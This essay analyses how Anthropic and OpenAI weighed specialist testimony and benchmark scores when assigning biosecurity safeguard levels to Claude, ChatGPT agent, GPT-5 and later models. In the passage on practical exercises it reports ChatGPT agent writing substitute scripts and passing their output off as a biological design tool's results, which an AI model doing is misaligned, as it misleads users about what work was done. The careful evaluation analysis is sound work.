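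Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, made the decision with the chief executive and explained it to TIME (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, only that it was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule out the risk. He cited the company's modeling and the uplift trials, where Opus 4 had done significantly better than both Google search and earlier models. The published interview mentions the specialists only as the people who graded the trials.

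Anthropic also had to decide whether to declare that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and this time the specialists' evidence weighed against doing so. The model scored 0.83 on the first virology task, enough to rule ASL-3 in by the company's own criteria, but Anthropic left the status undetermined. The lower score on the second task, the flawed plans in the uplift trial and the middling result on the 33 bioweapons questions are all reasonable grounds for this. The critical errors that Deloitte found are also a reasonable ground, but this testimony was again supporting evidence.

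All this evidence is less independent than it looks, because Deloitte's staff conducted the red teaming, graded the uplift trial with their own rubric, wrote the 33 questions and helped develop the virology tasks. They know the subject, and using the same firm makes results easier to compare. But if Deloitte is wrong about which steps would stop a novice, the red teaming and the numerical tests are likely to be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them would not reveal the error.

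### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Expert opinion carried more weight in the decision on Sonnet 4. Anthropic had to show that the model was below the threshold, and its two virology scores did not show this because both fell in the undetermined zone. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the model's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is a stronger claim than those two scores support.

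The uplift trial was better evidence. A ratio of 1.70 is comfortably below 2.8, at least if the published error is a standard deviation. However, the participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was "likely less capable", and the company described the results as initial. It planned more analysis and testing, but did not expect either to change its determination.

The remaining evidence was Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. If Deloitte had instead reported that Sonnet 4, like Opus 4, substantially increased risk in parts of the process, Anthropic would have had two undetermined virology scores, a reassuring trial of a weaker version and a warning from specialists. It is hard to see how it could have called that a compelling case for safety. The specialists' testimony was therefore probably decisive, or nearly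 so, in keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

A skeptic could argue that Anthropic might have relied on the uplift trial and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 regardless. Its earlier plan covered only the most advanced model, so it may never have seriously considered ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not publish enough of its reasoning to rule this out.

The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is reassuring only if that model was itself safe to release under ASL-2. Its virology score was also in the undetermined zone, and Deloitte's judgment was again one of the reasons for clearing it. The case for Sonnet 4 therefore relied on Deloitte for both the comparison and the earlier decision to clear Sonnet 3.7.

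In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic did not explain how it had determined that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, or which tests the conclusion depended on. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that this does not mean Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman also called the marks for the uplift trial and the 33 questions "absurd". A commenter could not understand why Anthropic considered one model dangerous but not the other.

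Stein-Perlman also found that Anthropic had changed how it treated LAB-Bench without explaining why. LAB-Bench is a public set of questions on practical biology by the research organization FutureHouse. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that the test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3. For the Claude 4 models, it dropped this remark and reported the results against a threshold that required human-level scores on all four parts. Opus 4 reached human level on three parts and missed the fourth, which tests reading scientific figures. A reader who had not seen the earlier system card might find this result reassuring without knowing that Anthropic had stopped relying on the test to rule out ASL-3.

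The complaint about Sonnet 4 is fair on the published numbers, but Anthropic may have had better grounds for its decision in the results and thresholds that it withheld as sensitive and showed only to its testing partners.

### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic's policy also required it to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level of protections. Anthropic said it could confidently rule out that the model had reached the corresponding threshold, which concerns help to state programs, although it called its work on ASL-4 threats preliminary.

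The numerical evidence was thin. Anthropic declined to treat the creative biology questions as a strong rule-out. It also used six computational biology tasks developed with the AI company Faculty. Every model was clearly below the rule-out mark on four of them. Half of the outputs from the two new models were above the lower mark on the fifth task, and a substantial number were on the sixth. Specialists from Anthropic and Faculty read the transcripts, and Anthropic found that models could score very high on some tasks by searching the literature or remembering published results, without doing the analysis. It gave such scores little weight, which is reasonable for a test about new pathogens, but this too is an expert interpretation of a score.

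The remaining evidence came from one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity, who spent two days discussing weapon ideas and designs with several helpful-only model versions. This evaluation also had no fixed threshold. The expert found that Opus 4 gave some uplift "in at least one place" but was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7, and that it was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree.

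One expert's impression, formed over two days, that Opus 4 resembled Sonnet 3.7 seems to conflict with the view of the partners who found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Both impressions could be accurate, because helping a novice follow a known path and helping an expert design something new are different tasks. A second or third expert would have shown whether the resemblance was true of the model or only of one person's experience with it.

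If this expert had reported substantial uplift, Anthropic could hardly have claimed a confident rule-out based on the other tests, so the testimony was probably decisive in that sense. Its potential consequences were also greater than those of the alarm about ASL-3. Anthropic had the ASL-3 protections ready and could act on a warning with relatively little disruption. It did not have ASL-4 protections, and according to Perrigo it still considered itself vulnerable to theft by nation-states, so an alarming report could have delayed the release.

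On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticized this part of the decision on different grounds in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including "warning sign evaluations", tests chosen beforehand to show that a model was approaching ASL-4. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but noted that the detailed warning signs were still missing.

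One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. Either way, the missing tests matter for the weight given to expert judgment, because Anthropic had no warning signs agreed in advance against which to check the expert's impression.

### Epoch AI's critique and Anthropic's reasoning

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg examined whether tests like Anthropic's measure the risk, and concluded that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Skeptics of the risk emphasize the need for physical skills learned only by doing and for access to well-equipped laboratories. A trial in which people write plans is a poor test of either. Ho and Berg thought that skeptics may overstate both obstacles, partly because many people already have access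 to laboratories, but did not think the tests had answered the objection.

Ho and Berg nonetheless found Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The tests had made the danger plausible but did not establish it or allow the company to rule it out. This reasoning matches Anthropic's policy, which treats weak evidence as a reason for protection. They also remarked that one could call the exact decision process "rather opaque".

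This defense applies to too many models. If tests are too weak to rule out danger from Opus 4, they may also be too weak to rule it out for Sonnet 4 or for another company's model. Ho and Berg themselves noted that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini, which they considered broadly as capable as Opus 4, would do in Anthropic's uplift trial. Uncertainty justifies caution, but a company can't use it to decide which of two similarly capable models needs the protections. Anthropic decided by comparing Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with each other and with Sonnet 3.7, and Deloitte's impressions were a large part of the comparison.

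Ho and Berg also warned that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities, because safeguards cause friction. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told Perrigo earlier in May. Anthropic acted against that incentive when it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, which makes the decision more credible. The same incentive is a reason not to take the clearance of Sonnet 4 on trust.

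Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging the most important evidence. When Reed and colleagues checked the Claude 4 system card against the STREAM reporting standard, no test met more than 11 of the 23 criteria, even counting those it met only partially. But that version of STREAM covers only question sets and similar benchmarks, not uplift trials or red teaming, so they could not use it to assess the uplift ratio or Deloitte's findings.

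In its report on the deployment safeguards, Anthropic wrote that nobody could quantify the risk using solid real-world statistics, so it had adopted a "largely qualitative" interpretation of how strong the protections had to be. It identified the most likely paths to harm with help from Deloitte, SecureBio and an expert workshop, and aimed to put significant obstacles in those paths.

Anthropic gave a fuller public defense in September 2025. It conceded that written trials are imperfect substitutes for real attempts, but argued that they show a model could plausibly help a malicious non-expert more than the internet does. People using the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, had scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similarly designed experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without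 language models, so Anthropic saw the new result as a clearer warning sign.

This is a better answer to the charge that the trial was meaningless than to Ho and Berg's questions about the marks, because a rise from 25% to 63% is informative even if nobody can say what ratio would be dangerous. In the September post, Anthropic did not explain where 2.8 and 5 came from or repeat the testimony about a qualitatively different model. It attributed the activation to improved performance on its evaluations. It acknowledged in a footnote that the size of the risk, and even whether the company could estimate it meaningfully, was "a source of healthy debate within Anthropic". Four months after the release, the protections were still in place, and only the Opus 4 family had them.

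## ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's High designations

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. This was also a precaution, since OpenAI did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold, but the mix of evidence was different. ChatGPT agent scored nearly the same as o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, on the company's own question sets, while some of the specialists thought it could do new things.

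### The June notice

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. Its executives told the news site Axios the same thing, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI wrote that o3 was still below the threshold but did not explain why.

OpenAI had already put early versions of the protections into o3 and other models, and had used the experience to fix problems in how its staff reviewed flagged conversations. A committee of its board had reviewed the plan. OpenAI was investing in laboratory studies of whether a model helps novices with harmless tasks, but it chose not to wait for the results.

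This resembles Anthropic's decision after Sonnet 3.7 to protect its next top model regardless of the test results, but OpenAI's commitment was weaker. OpenAI had only forecast that some future model would need protection, and it still had to decide which one.

OpenAI also said that expert red teaming is difficult because most people who are good at getting around a model's safeguards can't judge whether the biology it gives them is dangerous, and most biologists have no experience getting around safeguards. OpenAI paired the two groups for its most sophisticated safeguard tests. To assess ChatGPT agent's underlying capabilities, it gave specialists a helpful-only version, so biologists could judge the answers without having to get around safeguards first.

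### Small gains and flat scores

OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High, reasoning that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of that level, the new one was a little better, and a series of small gains can take a model across the threshold.

There is a good case for this. If a company compares each model only with the previous one and ignores any gain under five points, scores could rise by almost 50 points over ten releases without prompting a review. Anthropic saw the same danger in its creative biology questions. But the argument doesn't show at which release a company should act. o3 was already near the threshold and had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument when it released o3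 in April. OpenAI needed evidence that ChatGPT agent was a step up to explain why it acted in July, and its question sets provided little such evidence.

On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions, a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent with web access scored no higher than earlier models. Every model OpenAI tested beat the human baseline, even the much older GPT-4o, so the results could not distinguish ChatGPT agent from the others or provide reassurance about its risk. On the tacit knowledge questions, ChatGPT agent scored between the two expert baselines, as did all the other models.

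ChatGPT agent clearly outperformed every earlier model only on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to fix errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had converted the test from a public multiple-choice set into 108 open-ended questions. The agent still scored below the median expert's 42%.

Even this lead depends on a correction to o3's score. OpenAI originally published a score of 43% for o3 with web access, which would have put it just above the median expert, but the score fell after OpenAI made further efforts to remove contamination, meaning cases where a model finds the answers online without working through the problem. For an attacker, it makes little difference whether a model works out an answer or looks it up, unless it finds the test's answer key. A strict correction therefore gives a better measure of reasoning but may hide some of the practical benefit of searching well, which was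 ChatGPT agent's main advantage over o3.

### What the specialists found

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested the helpful-only version through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. OpenAI reported that the testers judged it roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better where it could find and analyze several sources. They thought this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

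The evaluators had little numerical evidence. They gave ChatGPT agent hard questions that o3 usually got wrong and control questions that o3 always got right. In virology, it answered the 10 controls correctly and failed the 15 hard questions, just as o3 had. It scored below o3 on two other question sets, but those results are hard to interpret because the product seemed to change during testing. It stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds.

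The improvement appeared in World-Class Biology, a set of very difficult questions that only a few scientists could answer. SecureBio picked ten that depended on searching the literature and that o3 typically got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If ChatGPT agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would have got four or more right about 5% of the time. The gain is therefore probably real. But SecureBio had chosen questions that matched the new model's strengths and o3's weaknesses, so the result can't show how much better ChatGPT agent was in general.

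ChatGPT agent's results on the practical exercises were mixed. It was nearly perfect at a DNA design task and partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, getting past an error that had tended to stop earlier models. But when it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. o3 had done something similar. A novice who trusted such results could waste a lot of time.

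Two SecureBio virologists, who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, also spent about ten hours probing the model. They found it cited sources more accurately than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, and they thought this gave "a clearer pathway to potential harm".

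Question sets are likely to miss that last kind of improvement because each question tests one thing. Since the scores were mostly flat, SecureBio's findings made up much of the published evidence for the "incremental improvement" that OpenAI gave as its reason.

### Who the model would help

The seven biosafety and biosecurity experts who completed OpenAI's survey had each used the helpful-only version for three to five hours. Their ratings averaged about 7.7 out of 10, but the model's performance varied by task. It performed about as well as a specialist when they asked for information or troubleshooting advice. It did worse when it had to carry out tasks itself, such as working with biological design tools, perhaps because of technical glitches and incomplete responses.

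The surveyed experts thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgment. It could turn days of research into minutes for them. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need practical skills and critical judgment. The model also got details wrong, which could set even semi-experienced people back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

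This fits the High threshold poorly, because High concerns novices with basic training, like the undergraduate in the experts' example. Much of the testimony about that group is reassuring. The main exception is the experts' warning that the real threat comes "when a resourceful novice is willing to persist". It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because the experts hadn't watched novices use the model and were estimating from their own sessions what other people could do with it.

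OpenAI's baseline for High is the tools available in 2021, but SecureBio's testers mostly compared ChatGPT agent with o3. That comparison is the right one for OpenAI's argument about small gains, but it can't establish whether either model had crossed the High threshold. If o3 had already crossed it, a model no better than o3 could have crossed it too.

The testimony still supports caution. Specialists described expert-level answers, a clearer path to harm and a danger from persistent novices, so OpenAI could hardly have ruled out High capability. But the testimony does not show that a novice would succeed, so it could not establish that the model had High capability.

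While working out how someone might misuse the model, outside experts identified a second danger, that it could help specialists create, modify and spread known biological threats. This danger falls between OpenAI's thresholds, since High concerns novices and Critical concerns novel threats or full automation, but OpenAI designed its protections to cover it. The experts therefore influenced what the protections were for, as well as supplying evidence for activating them.

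### An upper limit from expert testimony

The Signature Science specialists designed scenarios to test whether a version of ChatGPT agent without safeguards could help create new biological threats, and they rated no session Critical. OpenAI reported that the model could pull together published work on modifying and creating threats, but that the experts found no significant uplift, beyond existing resources, in designing novel, feasible and dangerous threats.

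This was the only exercise in OpenAI's list of biological evaluations that it described as a test of novel threat design. Had the experts rated several sessions Critical, OpenAI could hardly have overruled them on the basis of question sets about laboratory troubleshooting. Their judgment was therefore probably decisive in keeping the designation from rising above High, though their role in reaching High is less clear.

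That is a lot of weight to place on one exercise, and OpenAI did not publish how many experts took part, how many sessions they ran or how long they spent. Their finding also seems to rest on a fine distinction, because bringing together scattered literature is itself part of designing something new. The experts apparently judged that the model did not do the difficult part. Outside readers would need at least a sanitized example to understand where the experts drew the line.

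### Reactions to the designation

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). He wrote that the company couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". He called the risk "very real", citing both OpenAI's evaluations and "those of our experts".

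Barak argued that materials are less of a barrier for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. Without protections, ChatGPT agent could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to a specialist's. The seven experts' ratings support this claim about knowledge but not a similar one about laboratory skills, which the experts thought an inexperienced user would still lack.

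Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. Teran is a consultant to the biosecurity program of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Teran's open questions were how well the protections would resist attempts to get around them, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it could catch a malicious user. These questions matter more after a company activates protections as a precaution, because it can no longer rule out the dangerous ability and the case for releasing the model depends on those protections.

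Readers can also easily miss the qualifications attached to "High." Nolan explained the designation as meaning that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although the same article later reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. The reading is understandable because OpenAI defines the threshold that way. A separate label for cases where OpenAI can't rule out that a model meets the threshold would have avoided the confusion.

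### How High became the default

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It again said it had no definitive evidence, and wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High. It treated GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable, and did not mention accumulating gains as it had before.

SecureBio also tested GPT-5, and its manual red teaming found the helpful-only version broadly similar to o3's. The scores were also similar, with the main GPT-5 reasoning model getting 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and o3 getting 42.0%. In SecureBio's agentic and long-form tests, helpful-only GPT-5 was slightly weaker than helpful-only o3 on two, slightly stronger on one and almost identical on another.

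In August, OpenAI designated GPT-5 as High without testimony about "qualitatively new capabilities" like that given for ChatGPT agent in July. This suggests OpenAI would probably have treated ChatGPT agent as High even if SecureBio had found nothing new, in which case the testimony was only supporting evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the protections were already running by August, so applying them to another model was easier, and removing them from a new flagship would have been awkward to explain.

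OpenAI did not quite override the specialists on GPT-5 either. They reported that the model was similar to o3, which is not reassuring if o3 was already close to the High threshold.

OpenAI gave less justification for later High designations. When it released GPT-5.5 in 2026, it wrote that it was "continuing to treat" the model as High, as it had the model's predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and gave no new reason. OpenAI also applied the designation to less powerful models, including GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its quick-response models to receive it. It designated all three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High, along with its August 2026 updates to Sol and Luna.

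High had in effect become the default for OpenAI's main models. This is sensible if nothing has made a newer, stronger model safer than an older one, and it saves specialists from re-establishing the same point every few months. But it also means that expert testimony about novices now has little influence on the designation, because experts who were alarmed would leave it unchanged and those who were reassured would need a strong enough case to reverse it.

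OpenAI again gave reasons for a High designation in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). It runs four question sets on laboratory skills, which it considers one of the main bottlenecks for novices. Astra scored above the mark on three, so OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. Two of the three may be saturated, and OpenAI was considering retiring them. OpenAI added that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It was still calling the designation precautionary almost 14 months after ChatGPT agent.

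One of the three passes depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra's raw score on the tacit knowledge questions was 63%, below the mark of 80%. It often declined to answer or gave only a cautious partial answer, and OpenAI counted all of these responses as correct to get an upper limit of 90%. On a 60-question test, those percentages mean 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. Astra would have needed ten of those 16 to be correct to reach 80%. That seems likely enough, given that it was right on 38 of the other 44, but the questions it refused may have been harder.

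### The expert testing that remained

OpenAI's published assessment of GPT-5's biological capabilities included nothing comparable to the seven invited experts or Signature Science's scenarios, but it did include a new question set, TroubleshootingBench. PhD scientists wrote up 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories, then introduced realistic mistakes for the model to find. Twelve other experts took the test to set a baseline. The test draws on experience that is hard to find online. Specialists therefore still contributed a great deal, but mostly before the model took the test.

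For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI listed four question sets under biological and chemical capabilities and no separate expert probing. Outside testing returned with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that SecureBio's specialists held open-ended conversations with the model and found nuanced scientific reasoning, including experimental plans on the scale of an ambitious postdoctoral project. The model usually recognized dangerous requests and gave only brief, high-level answers. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around this, and concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration".

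The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also tested GPT-5.5 in scenarios where it might help biology experts. It found no sign of a broad increase in national security-relevant biological capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. This is somewhat reassuring about the pace of change, but OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, so the comparison gives no reason to think that GPT-5.5 was below that threshold.

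For GPT-5.6 Sol, outsiders can compare OpenAI's summary with the testers' own account, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have softened what the testers found. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, though people still had to make up for the model's limited judgment and perspective. OpenAI reported that Sol could give substantial uplift to some users, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience, and mentioned a similar limitation.

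The specialists, from the seven experts in 2025 to SecureBio's staff in 2026, have thus warned most consistently about help for people who already have training. This danger falls between OpenAI's two thresholds. OpenAI continued to guard against it, but no threshold requires the company to decide how much of it is acceptable.

SecureBio also tested Sol's safeguards after the model's limited release. Sol answered 99% of harmless biology prompts properly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%. Two models with the same designation can evidently have safeguards of quite different strength.

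### Ruling out Critical

As High designations became routine, the more consequential question was whether a model had reached Critical, meaning it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could engineer a biological threat without human intervention.

The evidence against a Critical designation changed considerably after Signature Science's sessions. OpenAI's question sets for GPT-5 were all about laboratory work and knowledge of known threats. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used two automated tests of biological design. The first asked the model to identify which proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level of concern, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. The second asked it to design DNA sequences that beat those from a free design program. OpenAI proposed an 80% win rate as the level of concern, and GPT-5.5 scored about 14%.

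OpenAI also compared the biochemistry knowledge of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and decided beforehand that a 30-point gain would warrant investigation. The gain was 1.35 points. This was an odd rule to adopt after OpenAI's argument about ChatGPT agent, because two consecutive 29-point gains would not have triggered an investigation. OpenAI did not use this test for GPT-5.6.

Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI surveyed 20 independent experts about the two design tests. Using the survey and advice from its own specialists, it lowered the threshold for the first test from 50% to 30% and raised the threshold for the second from 80% to 90%. The scores were so low that neither change affected the outcome, but the size of the changes, in opposite directions, shows how unsettled the thresholds were.

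The protein test had a worse problem because OpenAI didn't tell the model how many of the five candidates in each question to choose. Only one was correct, and anyone who knew that could presumably score about 20% by guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero, so the low scores may partly reflect uncertainty about how many proteins to pick. OpenAI later found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number from a label left in the test's software. It retired both tests with Astra, and it dropped the DNA test because another computer model was marking the designs and might be wrong.

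For Astra, OpenAI relied on four tests that use real experimental data. It based the High thresholds mostly on experts' scores on the same questions, and the Critical thresholds largely on experts' opinions of what score would be worrying.

| Threshold | What the model has to do | Mark | Main source of the mark | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 31% | Experts' scores, 80th percentile | 56% (63%) |
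| High | Fix published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Experts' scores, 80th percentile | 41% (45%) |
| High | Answer tacit knowledge questions | 80% | Experts' consensus answers | 63% (90%) |
| High | Fix unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Experts' scores, 80th percentile | 48% (63%) |
| Critical | Predict how well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.60 | Advice from internal and external experts | 0.53 |
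| Critical | Predict the effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predict measured interactions between viruses and hosts | 0.75 | Internal discussion and the same survey | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predict the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | The same, with a statistical baseline | 12.58 |

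The scores in parentheses count refusals as correct, and the Critical scores are the best from the versions OpenAI tested. The origin of the ProtocolQA mark is unclear, because OpenAI described 54% as the experts' consensus score in 2025 but as the 80th percentile in 2026.

Astra missed all four Critical marks, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The inference is that a model that struggles with a restricted prediction task is unlikely to manage the harder, open-ended work of designing a new pathogen. This is reasonable evidence for ruling out a Critical capability, and unlike Signature Science's ratings, the scores don't depend on anyone's impression of a conversation. But OpenAI wrote that setting the marks was "difficult" for the three new tests and called its approach preliminary. It did not publish how much the 14 experts disagreed. For the gene-therapy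 test, where Astra came closest, a mark of 0.50 would have reversed the result.

The same test may not be measuring what changes between models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra scored 0.528, 0.529 and 0.528, but OpenAI reported that SecureBio found Astra much better than Sol at rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers. Across six tasks, Astra reached 83% of the original performance and Sol reached 69%. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that produced usable protein designs within that task's limits on time and computing.

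Specialists still had to interpret some of these results. Astra's answer was the first to earn full marks on SecureBio's test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, but SecureBio's experts reviewed it and found possible problems with efficiency and reliability that an automated score would not have shown. They were unsure whether it would work in practice.

The four tests also cover only part of the threshold. OpenAI named creative ideation, the ability to think of a dangerous new approach, as one of the important bottlenecks on the way to Critical, along with the design of new pathogens. All four tests are about design, and none measures ideation or whether a model could carry out a whole project without help.

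OpenAI had begun to prepare for such cases before Astra. For GPT-5.6, it wrote four scenarios involving novel threats, with feedback from independent experts and its Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group. It shared the scenarios only with a few trusted outsiders. The work led to six new tasks for testing its protections, which caught 93.5% of the important prompts from red teamers attempting those tasks. These scenarios test how well OpenAI could block a Critical model, but they can't establish whether it has one.

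## Expert-reported weaknesses as the reason for staying below the higher threshold

OpenAI used test scores to argue that Astra was below its Critical threshold. Anthropic faced a similar question about its Mythos models in 2026 and relied much more on what specialists said the models did badly. It gave those weaknesses as its main reason for placing each model below CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. For Claude Opus 4, by contrast, the most prominent expert testimony had been alarming and had supported a decision to add protections.

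### CB-1 as the default

CB-1 covers known weapons and requires that a model significantly help people with a basic technical background. It closely follows the threshold that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic still said it was hard to be sure whether any model could give that much help, but it stopped trying to settle the question for each release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it would classify the model as CB-1 by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". Red teamers had found the model very capable, and it was stronger than earlier models for which Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1.

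The default was in effect well before then. According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the most capable model still under ordinary ASL-2 protections was Claude Sonnet 4, which was nine months old. Every more capable model had the ASL-3 protections. Specialists could do little to change the default, as with OpenAI's High designations.

The question of whether models had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, was still unresolved. In the same report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced groups produce such weapons, and it rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". Its only protection specific to novel weapons was to keep monitoring its models' capabilities, and it mentioned classifiers as a possible later step.

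In April, Anthropic also explained that its new policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk after protections. The company still has to address whether a model has crossed each threshold. When it was uncertain about CB-1, it treated the model as having crossed the threshold, but for CB-2 it gave its best judgment, which was always that the model was below. One likely reason for the difference is that the CB-1 protections already existed.

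### Mythos Preview and the expert panel

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, mainly because of its hacking ability. The company wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. It believed the risk from novel weapons would have stayed low even if it had released the model to everyone.

More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, tested whether the model could help someone cause a biological catastrophe significantly worse than COVID-19. Two chemical weapons experts did the same for chemistry. The experts graded uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plans from 0 to 3, and scored the model on eight abilities that earlier models had lacked.

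The median uplift grade was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave the model a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Under Anthropic's rule, a signal of CB-2 required top grades from at least a third of the experts, or about five on this panel.

The written comments explain the grades. Anthropic reported that the model could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session, but rarely offered ideas that were not already in the literature. It favored complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. It presented guesses as confidently as established facts, and it tended to build on users' wrong assumptions without questioning them.

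Several experts independently observed that the model helped most where they knew least. One of them warned that this might partly be an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. If so, the panel's uplift grades may be somewhat too high, because a virologist assessing a whole weapons project has to judge much that is outside their specialty.

Anthropic also ran two trials with PhD biologists who had no background in weapons or defense. In the first, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus that scientists had already made and written about. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would guarantee failure.

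| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists using Mythos Preview averaged well above 1.8 critical failures, the level below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. Their best protocol had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6. The biologists seem to have contributed little, since the model did about as well without them, although five runs are too few to be sure. Opus 4.6 also did worse than the older Opus 4.5, whose users had an extra day to complete their 16 hours of work, so a difference of one failure probably means little.

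This trial was about a known virus, so it was evidence about CB-1. Anthropic applied the CB-1 protections despite the reassuring result, which shows that such a result could do little to change the default.

The second trial addressed CB-2. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if at least one plan was both heavily assisted by the model and credible enough to carry out, and if the results were distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan qualified, and the graders thought the results were much like those from earlier models. The red-team specialists, however, usually reached a largely feasible plan with the model. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplied its users' existing skill.

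One automated test suggested greater capability than the experts had reported. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies, gave Mythos Preview measurements of some RNA sequences and asked it to predict the properties of others and design better ones. Dyno had given the same test to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, the model beat three quarters of them at both tasks, and it beat 90% of them at prediction, but it did not match the best person at either.

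Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 because specialists reported that it was limited in open-ended reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. Their testimony was probably decisive, since enough top grades would have indicated CB-2 under the company's own rule. The failed planning trial also supported the decision, but experts had graded that too.

### The evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2

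On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone with extra filters, while vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some filters lifted. Anthropic said the model was "near the border" of CB-2 and that its decision was much less clear than for any earlier model.

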